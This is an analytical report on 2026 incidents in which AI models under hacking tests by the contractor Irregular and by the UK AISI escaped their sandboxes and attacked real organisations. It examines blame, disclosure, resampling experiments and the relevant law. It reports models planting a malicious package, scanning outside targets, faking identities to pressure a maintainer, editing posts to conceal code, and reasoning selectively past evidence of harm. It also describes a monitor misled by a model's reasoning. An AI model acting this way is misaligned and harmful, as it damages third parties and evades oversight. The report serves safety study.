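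The fault appeared in January, April, May and July. Constantin wrote in September that the incidents had happened in May, which is right for Google but not for the group as a whole. The recurrence suggests that the firm had no routine check that could catch the fault, whereas a fault confined to one month would look like a single bad configuration.

### Why did Google wait?

Google had known about its case since the end of July but said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. It explained that it felt the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed the case only when The Wall Street Journal was reporting it.

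Google's position has some merit. Adkins said that Google had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. If Gemini took nothing and stopped by itself, the people with the strongest claim to be told already knew. That doesn't settle whether any law required more.

But the other three developers had published comparable cases by early August, and Google's silence gave the public a wrong idea of how far the problem extended. In August, Irregular refused to tell Martin whether the fault had affected other clients. It later said that it had already notified Google by then. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, in which case Google's decision to stay silent also limited what Irregular could say.

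### How did Anthropic miss Incident D?

Anthropic's first count left out a set of transcripts that included Incident D. To search a very large number of transcripts quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent (an "agentic search"), which missed some tests that had internet access.

Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. This led to the discovery of a fourth incident before METR's review had started.

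A wider search of about 481 million transcripts followed. It covered everything from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities, as well as training environments and logs from secondary agents that a model had started. The search found no new incidents of "similar or worse severity". It may have found milder cases, but Anthropic does not give a number.

One reason for doubt is that Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, and an AI reviewer can be misled by the reasoning it reads. When Anthropic tested some new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, they missed Incident A because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The wide search did flag Incident A, but it might still have missed a run with equally persuasive reasoning and less obvious damage.

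OpenAI, Meta and Google have published less about their searches than Anthropic has. Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI relied on Irregular for part of its account. Anthropic had its own transcripts and a strong reason to look carefully, and it still missed an incident the first time. The other three companies' counts are therefore more likely than Anthropic's to be too low.

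### Irregular's post-mortem

Irregular's August account focuses on the malicious-employee test and its matching company name. It also mentions a run in which a model ended up on a second website with a somewhat similar name and obtained publicly posted credentials. It does not describe the malicious package in Incident A or the 9,000 scanned targets in Incident C.

Irregular said it had disabled the affected test, reviewed the relevant logs and made sure the affected parties were notified. It promised an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security, a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with clients, and repeated checks of fictional names. It also announced a white paper on safe testing.

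More seriously, Irregular wrote in the summary at the top that it had timed the report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", when Google had not yet commented publicly. Irregular has since said that it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Further down in the report, Irregular wrote, accurately, that it had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures. Anyone who read only the summary would have concluded that the list of affected developers was complete.

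Perhaps Irregular knew that Google did not intend to comment and so did not count it as relevant. That would explain the sentence, but a reader in August could not have known it.

### Was it really a single scenario?

Irregular also wrote that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Anthropic's September report is consistent with its earlier statement, since it describes Incident B as four runs of the same test and lists the other incidents separately.

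Irregular may have meant only the matching name, which is one way to reconcile the two statements. That explanation works for Incident B and OpenAI's case, and probably for Google's. It does not work for Incidents A and C, because neither depended on a company's name. In Incident A, the model published a package for anyone to install. In Incident C, it looked for other targets after failing to reach the intended one.

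Irregular might instead be using "scenario" more broadly than Anthropic does, to mean a shared environment for several exercises. A spokesperson had told Martin a week earlier that the cases involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", which is easier to defend because several different tests can run on machines with the same faulty network settings. But the post-mortem describes the single scenario as one particular test, with one threat and one fictional company, so this reading does not fit well either.

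Anthropic's version is more convincing because Anthropic had the transcripts, gave details of all three incidents, and carried out its review with Irregular. Irregular's post does not dispute Anthropic's description or explain how Incidents A and C fit its own. Most likely, the same kind of fault, an open connection, affected several tests, and in one of them a badly chosen name led models from several developers to the same victim.

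If a single scenario had been at fault, Irregular could have retired it and changed the name. A fault shared by several tests requires the firm to check the network for every test it runs. Irregular said it had disabled "the affected evaluation", in the singular, whereas OpenAI wrote that Irregular had paused "the evaluations". Irregular's wider promises, including better containment, suggest that it understood the need to go beyond one test.

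Even so, the simpler version spread. Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, an interview with Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo, repeated that the incident came from a single scenario. In September, Constantin described the affair as one incident with four announcements. That description is misleading because the victims, the dates and the damage all differed, though Constantin was right that one supplier's mistake is less alarming than four developers independently losing control of their models.

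### What the critics said

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collected reactions from three security specialists. The most detailed came from Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, who objected to Irregular merging the cases. He said, "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". This seems clearly right. If a locksmith fits the same defective lock on several houses and burglars enter three of them, there have been three burglaries, even though the defect is the same.

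Woodward also saw a contradiction in Irregular's statement that internet access was a problem behind many incidents at multiple organisations. This objection is weaker, because Irregular may have been referring to incidents outside its own tests, such as AISI's.

Woodward also criticized the post's account of how the name came to match a real domain. It gave three explanations: staff made an oversight, the real domain was not widely known, and new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Woodward argued that only one could be the actual cause, but the first two are compatible, since a hurried check could easily miss an obscure website. Irregular proposed to recheck names before each run, which would catch a domain registered after the test was designed. If the domain already existed by then, repeating the same check might miss it again. Irregular has not said whether it did.

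Woodward also noted Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of any breach of a customer's systems. Irregular's customers were the developers, not the organisations that the models attacked, and Anthropic had already reported that its model had reached one victim's production database. Woodward thought the statement was probably true as intended but could mislead because of its position in the post.

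The other two critics were harsher. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, called the post embarrassing and "full of excuses". Irregular had explained that its logs are hard to monitor because a hacking test naturally looks suspicious. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, responded that this was essentially the firm's job, and that it should have solved the problem before selling the service.

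Elze's point about the network is fair, because one simple check would have exposed the fault even if nobody had read the logs. Given how many false alarms a hacking test produces, the criticism about the logs is harsh.

The Record wrongly reported that the post contained nothing new. Irregular had given an upper limit on the incident rate and explained what the affected test was for. The Record also wrote that Irregular had not said whether the third parties had been notified, but the published post says they had. Neither mistake affects the main complaint that, as Woodward put it, "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." The post doesn't give the total number of incidents or their dates, or name anyone responsible for the fixes.

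AISI's report on its own incidents, published the same month, shows that a tester can disclose more. The Record noted that the institute named the models, said how many events there were and what they involved, and gave the times they were detected. This was easier for AISI because it is a government body and does not depend on developers for income. A commercial firm would need its clients' permission to publish some of these details, but it could presumably give a total without identifying anyone.

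### What Irregular has said since

Irregular's later statements add little about the incidents. Nevo told Calcalist in August that the firm had investigated "what happened and what all the effects were", and admitted that it still had a lot to improve. But the post-mortem, published around the same time, described the audit as still under way.

In an interview that Globes published on 22 September, Nevo said Irregular had concluded its analysis and had lost no clients. Nevo said relationships with them had grown stronger because they wanted Irregular to lead joint research on how to proceed. At least part of the interview took place before Google's case became public. When it did, a spokesperson said Irregular had resolved "all known issues" on its side weeks earlier.

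Irregular does not appear to have published a total number of incidents or the full results of its analysis. The developers' own counts add up to nine, with four for Anthropic, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta, but the developers counted differently. Anthropic counted four runs against one company as a single incident, while Google counted three separate companies. Only Irregular has worked with all four developers on these tests, so it is in the best position to produce a consistent count, including any clients not yet publicly named.

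In early November, Irregular was still preparing its white paper and had not announced a publication date, according to EconoTimes.

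## Who was at fault: the testing firm, the developer or the model?

Irregular left an internet connection open, Anthropic told its models that there wasn't one, and the models attacked real organisations despite signs that the targets were real. In July 2026 Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up. By September it had concluded that its models had also behaved badly. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic because the other three developers have published little.

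### The case against Irregular

Four developers trained their models separately, but all four had the same kind of accident in tests that Irregular built. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test networks had been sealed as intended.

Some of Irregular's scenarios also made an open internet connection more dangerous. The best-known example is the company name that matched a real one, but Incident A had a similar problem. A document on the fictional network told new employees to install a certain Python package from PyPI, where no package of that name existed. Anyone who registered the name could get their own code onto the company's machines. Mythos 5 spotted this and registered the name on the real PyPI. Anthropic finds it plausible that this was the intended solution but isn't sure. If it was, the test needed a private copy of PyPI, and the only safeguard meant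 to keep the model off the public one was a network setting that nobody had checked.

In Incident C, the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model searched for the missing target and ended up on the public internet. Anthropic does not say who chose the 24-hour limit.

If the two companies misunderstood each other, as Anthropic says, they would share the blame for the open connection. Outsiders can't tell whose misunderstanding it was without seeing the contract or the messages between them. But a misunderstanding with one client would not explain why the same thing happened with three other clients.

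### The case against the developer

Anthropic's prompts wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and did not say which systems were in scope. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably never have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope.

Incident D is the clearest case of a fault on Anthropic's side. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. The model recognised this and used a command to abandon the task, as a developer would want when a task becomes impossible, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

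Anthropic could also have noticed much sooner, since it had the transcripts. It admitted in August that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had expanded its monitoring of AI agents earlier in the year, but had not covered evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". In Incident B, the model found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" in the victim's system, which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. Live monitoring of the first run might have spared the victim the later ones.

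In its July report, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It presented this as part of a blameless post-mortem, which reviews an accident without assigning blame, so the statement doesn't mean that Irregular was not at fault.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind about the model

In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means whether a model reliably acts as its developer intends, which includes respecting limits. Anthropic argued that the models had been misinformed and so had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. But it criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish its package.

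By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. Its full assessment on 9 September called the alignment problems biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Because Anthropic sells models, it has an interest in blaming the test environment, which makes this revision more credible than the original claim.

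One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet. Researchers took each result the model had received during Incident A, such as a web page or an error message, and showed it to a fresh copy of the model without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% that way.

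Bias explains only part of that gap. The fresh copies answered a direct question, whereas Mythos 5 was commenting in passing and said nothing about 27% of the results. It had also been told that it had no internet access, and a careful reasoner who trusted that statement would have discounted some of the evidence. But Mythos 5 dismissed nearly all of it, and some of its arguments were poor, such as taking the 2026 date on the systems as proof that the environment was staged.

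The model's answers to questions were also inconsistent. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after deciding to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility up to 88% of the time, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when researchers said its answer was a private note that the operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise.

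Anthropic also used tools that try to interpret a model's internal activity, and found hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive.

### What made the models stop?

The most informative experiments used resampling, which means re-running an incident, as was done with Incident C. Researchers also changed something the model had seen and counted how often it still took the harmful action. The experiments involved no real systems.

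| Model | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Said it might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but acted outside the sandbox just as often (about 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of re-runs |
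| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the scope, immediately before its next action | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a years-old business | Acted against it in 67%, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the target's system saying access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23%, nearly always just reading data |
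| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Always left it alone |
| Research model | Permission to abandon a broken task, with no penalty | Abandoned it within four turns in every re-run |

These results count against the models. Mythos 5 became much more willing to say that the internet might be real, but its behavior didn't clearly change. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. When asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that it had none.

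The same results also count against Anthropic's prompts, because explicit instructions worked much better than evidence. A note forbidding access stopped Opus 4.7 completely, and the research model gave up readily once it had a way to do so. Anthropic could easily have added a sentence about scope to its prompts.

A clearer prompt might not have kept Mythos 5 offline. If a reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, a sentence at the top of the prompt could have had little influence hundreds of actions later. Anthropic did not test this directly, and a model may give more weight to its original instructions than to a passing reminder. Still, Anthropic's view in July that a clearer prompt would probably have kept Claude offline now looks somewhat optimistic.

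The edited transcripts used for resampling don't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and a model restarted halfway through an attack may continue partly because the attack is already under way. Other AI models classified most of the outputs, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

### Replicating the incident from scratch

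Anthropic built a simulated CTF whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, to avoid starting from a transcript that already contained bad behaviour. An AI "auditor" simulated the internet's responses to the model's actions. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

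Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Among the five other models tested, it ranged from 12% for Sonnet 5 to 39% for Opus 4.8. If the test environment were the only cause, the models should have behaved more alike.

Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real-world rates. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often a model in ordinary use faces an impossible task with unclear permissions. A bigger difficulty is that the models were right whenever they said their environment was simulated. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the infrastructure as real but decided that the people were bots or actors. A model that attacks only fake targets would be harmless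 if it could reliably tell which ones were fake, but the 2026 incidents showed that these models could not.

A second set of simulations used ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models here, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5 was therefore more unusual in how readily it would harm outsiders than in how often it tested the limits of its environment.

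### Who made the model that way?

Nobody can hold a model responsible the way they can a company. If Mythos 5 was at fault, the next question is why Anthropic trained and used a model that behaved like this.

Anthropic found no single root cause, but it now regards its choice between two versions of Mythos 5 as a mistake. One version was trained on a few exercises designed to teach it boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic had weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it.

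Anthropic later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a broader set of these exercises. This copy's reasoning was less biased, averaging about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with about 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic now says that removing the exercises probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

The reasons to blame the model are therefore largely further reasons to blame its developer, and Irregular had no known part in these training decisions. But Irregular can't use the model's behaviour as a defence, because a test network has to be safe even if the model behaves badly. AISI (2026) drew the same conclusion after its own accident.

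### The UK government's accident

AISI's case is a useful comparison because several developers' models took the same kind of test, and no commercial testing firm was involved. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' misuse classifiers. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs between 25 and 28 July.

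In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

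Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 for this model, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, in one of its 35 runs, or about 3%. The five remaining models took none in their 44 combined runs. This looks like strong evidence that the model matters, although the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, which later agents found and used. Sol, for instance, used an access token that another developer's model had left there.

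AISI accepted part of the blame because it had misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which made the task seem impossible without going beyond the scope. But models also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with the correct instructions. A reader's comment under *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes the prompt as including the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". That is normal advice for a hacking exercise, but it may have encouraged models to persist in unsanctioned ways.

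Unlike Anthropic's prompts, AISI's set a scope. According to OpenAI, they identified the networks the models could attack and named several systems that were off limits. They did not explain what the models could and could not do with the internet. This partial scope failed to restrain Mythos 5 in about a fifth of its runs, which is another reason to doubt that a better prompt alone would have prevented the incidents at Irregular.

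AISI's researchers then ran their own resampling experiments and shared findings with Anthropic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how they edited the summary that the model had written of its progress just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" cut attacks to 3 in 25. As in Anthropic's experiments, an order reduced attacks far more than evidence did, but didn't prevent all of them.

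The problem also affected OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, which may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was in an alignment test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that, in separate simulations, Astra made such attacks more often than either of those earlier OpenAI models, so newer models are not reliably safer to test.

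### Did outside contracting cause the accidents?

Models have attacked real organisations during tests that involved no contractor. AISI ran its tests on its own systems, and OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from an internal test, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July. If the four developers had run all their hacking tests themselves instead of hiring Irregular, they would still have faced the basic danger of a capable model with reduced safeguards and a strong push to finish its task.

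Contracting probably made the fault harder to notice. AISI's security team was monitoring traffic leaving its own systems. It spotted unusual transfers within about three days of the first unsanctioned action, then stopped all the runs within an hour. The fault in Irregular's tests went unnoticed from January to July, while Irregular ran the network and Anthropic held the transcripts. The comparison is a little unfair, because AISI's team detected the problem through a model's use of Tor, an anonymity network that security teams tend to look out for. Even so, an organisation that runs its own tests avoids the risk of misunderstanding a contractor about whether the network is sealed.

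When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it also found misconfigured sandboxes. Models had made use of the misconfigurations, but unlike in Irregular's tests, none had compromised an outside system. Anthropic's containment may have been better than Irregular's, or the tests may have been different. Anthropic has not published how many tests of each kind it ran.

Because four developers used the same contractor, its mistake also affected all four. An error in Anthropic's own sandbox would have affected only Anthropic's models. But once Anthropic found the fault and told Irregular, the firm could correct it for all its clients and warn the others, which it did within days.

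## Which laws and standards bind a testing firm?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States place their duties on developers. They bind a testing firm like Irregular only indirectly, usually when a developer writes matching terms into the firm's contract. General law still applies, so a firm whose test ends in a real break-in could face criminal charges or a lawsuit. But lawmakers wrote the computer-crime statutes with human hackers in mind, and they are poorly suited to a break-in that a model causes by accident.

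### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning its developer. Extra duties apply if the model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers for neglecting them was due to start in August 2026.

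The call for outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody qualified. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk and suitable information-security protocols, and must agree to protect confidential information.

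That is the closest any of these AI rules comes to regulating a testing firm's own security, and it is vague. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models without specifying what this means. A suitable security protocol is just as open to interpretation. The Code contains no instruction for evaluators to seal a test network or check that it is sealed. If a tester's protocols were poor, the Commission would have to pursue the developer, whose only recourse would be its contract with the tester.

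More directly, the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and these experts must be independent of AI developers. A firm that depends on developers for its income would probably not be eligible.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could simply report that.

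SB 53 gives the public some information about testing but places no duty on the testers. Its emphasis on protecting model weights also doesn't address the main danger in a hacking test, which is that a tester lets the model onto the internet. Testers don't normally hold the weights, so this could happen even if the developer protected the weights perfectly.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not regulate the testing firms they hire. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to the California law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

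Congress may override parts of both laws. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported on a bipartisan discussion draft that would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes two other federal proposals. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would introduce security testing and independent audits for frontier systems, and the audits might eventually bring testing firms under scrutiny. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department, rather than testing firms, to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident.

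### The US voluntary framework

The federal government's own scheme for testing hacking ability began with the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

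Officials finalised the details of the US voluntary AI safety tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed their break-ins, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The White House did not publish the details, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), they were still secret in mid-October.

According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models. During the 30-day review, employees would have limited access to a model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. These measures are more specific than anything in the Code or the state laws, but the report does not make clear whether they apply to a private firm testing the same model at the same time. If they don't, a contractor could run the model elsewhere with reduced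 safeguards while the government guarded it closely.

Voluntary rules can still have legal effects. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that when many companies join a voluntary scheme, it tends to become the standard of care that others expect of them. A court might then use that standard to judge whether a testing firm was careless. But a firm outside the scheme can't easily follow the standard while the framework is secret.

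In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory plan built around independent audits and internal controls. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. The auditors will examine developers and could ask how a developer checks its testing firms, but the published deadlines don't require this.

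### Access levels

The laws do not specify how much access to a model an evaluator should have, or how secure the evaluator must be in return. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the three standards the Code recognises as "appropriate".

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
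| AL2, "the state of the art" | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Examine all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Very large jumps, or when the release depends on the results |

Giving evaluators more access makes their tests more accurate but exposes more information to theft. An evaluator that can study a model's safety classifiers learns how to get around them. Detailed outputs can reveal trade secrets such as the model's size, and an evaluator that works for several developers may accidentally carry one client's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest countermeasures from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, minimal permissions, confidentiality agreements and records of who opened which file.

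These measures are sensible protection against people, but they would not have kept Mythos 5 off the internet. The paper's discussion of security risks is mostly about leaks, theft and deliberate misuse by the evaluator. Its scale of access doesn't track the danger of an escape either. A tester with only the simplest kind of access can still receive a helpful-only model with its classifiers off, connect it to hacking tools and run it on a badly sealed network. As far as outsiders know, those conditions were enough for the Irregular incidents to happen.

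The paper also treats time as a form of access. Evaluators have had anything from less than a week before a release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Irregular's usual 48 to 72 hours is at the short end, and a shorter evaluation gives a firm less time to check both its network and its results.

### The Frontier Model Forum report

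The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a report on third-party assessments in 2025. The report describes members' practices and gives their view of how outside testing should work, but it is not binding.

The report distinguishes three uses for an outsider. An outsider can confirm the developer's own work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, for instance by asking whether a CTF measures real hacking skill or just puzzle-solving. It can test the model with its own methods, which might expose something the developer's methods missed. It can also supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Irregular's work can fit more than one of these descriptions, since it ran its own suites on OpenAI's Astra and also built tests that Anthropic ran itself.

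The Forum expects assessors to handle data strictly, respect confidentiality agreements and control access to sensitive information. Before they receive privileged access, they should show that they can do this. The report adds that assessors should give sufficient security guarantees, particularly when a developer gives them a model with fewer safeguards than the released version. This describes Irregular's situation well, but the report does not define what makes a guarantee sufficient.

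The Forum wrote that technical standards for these evaluations did not yet exist and that accreditation was at an early stage. It also listed secure environments for testing dangerous abilities among the areas that needed more work. The four developers whose models later escaped from Irregular's tests were all Forum members, so the industry had identified the general problem before the accidents.

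### What do ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 cover?

A client that wants more than a testing firm's own assurances can ask it for a general security certificate. None of the AI laws discussed here requires testing firms to hold one, but a contract could.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company lists its risks, chooses controls to reduce them and keeps reviewing both. The 2022 edition includes 93 controls, such as staff screening, locked rooms, backups and separate networks, and the company must justify leaving any out. An outside body audits the company and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

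SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession and produces an accountant's report instead of a certificate. The company describes its system and controls, and the accountant judges them against security criteria. The company can add other subjects, such as confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

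Both are useful evidence that a firm looks after its clients' data, but they don't necessarily show that a model can't get out of the firm's test networks. Suppose an auditor finds that the firm that built the imaginary bakery uses two-step logins, closes old accounts promptly and encrypts transcripts. The firm passes even though the bakery's web server can still reach the public internet, because the firm chose to have its offices and client files audited but not its test networks.

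Including the test networks in the audit might not be enough. The auditor could pick 25 network changes and confirm that a manager approved each one. If the managers all wrongly believed that the network was sealed, the approvals would be in order but the connection would remain open. An auditor usually checks whether a company follows the controls it has chosen, and those controls mainly deal with outsiders getting in and data getting out. The firm itself would have to identify the unusual risk of a model that starts inside the network with instructions to hack.

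A testing firm could close this gap by adopting a control such as "no machine in a sealed test can reach a public address", which the auditor could test with a single web request. A developer should therefore ask which systems and controls the audit covered before relying on the certificate. Laboratory accreditation and the security guidance issued since the incidents offer other ways to examine such controls.

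### Is it a crime if the model does the hacking?

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to testing firms as to anyone else. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that it would be a crime for a person to knowingly use an unknown flaw to break into another organisation's systems. It is much harder to say who committed a crime when a model broke in and nobody had told it to attack that organisation.

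The case for criminal liability rests on recklessness. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They argue that disabling a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some outside connection could be reckless. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a programmer whose program copied itself between computers and did damage without further direction, and *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had unintended effects on a customer's car.

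A serious weakness of this theory is that this part of the CFAA requires the access to be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to its customers' cars. Nobody at Irregular or Anthropic is known to have wanted a model to enter a real company's systems, and both companies say they thought the network was sealed. A prosecutor could reply that the companies intended the model to break into the named target, and that in Incident B the name led to a real business. But they believed the target was their own simulation, which is close to the opposite of knowingly trespassing.

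The recklessness argument is stronger against a tester that knew about the connection. OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face break-in deliberately included one outside connection, through a proxy, and AISI gave its models internet access on purpose. Even then, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody intended the unauthorised access. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

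Authorisation is a smaller obstacle. In *Van Buren* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access under the CFAA merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. Ropes & Gray think this could complicate cases about AI agents. The ruling would make little difference here, because a model that exploits a flaw or uses a stolen password was never entitled to enter. A developer's prompt can't give permission to attack somebody else's computer either. The harder case is a website whose owner has publicly posted working credentials, as happened in one run that Irregular described.

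The June executive order directs the US Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI. This makes an investigation more likely but does not change what a prosecutor must prove.

British law is at least as difficult to apply. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only if a person intends to secure access and knows that it is unauthorised. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that such intent seems to be missing when a model breaks out of a test, and that the law may have a gap for companies that negligently or recklessly release a dangerous system. Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but also requires the person to know that the act was unauthorised. Irregular is Israeli, so Israel's computer-crime law may also matter.

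### Who might owe damages?

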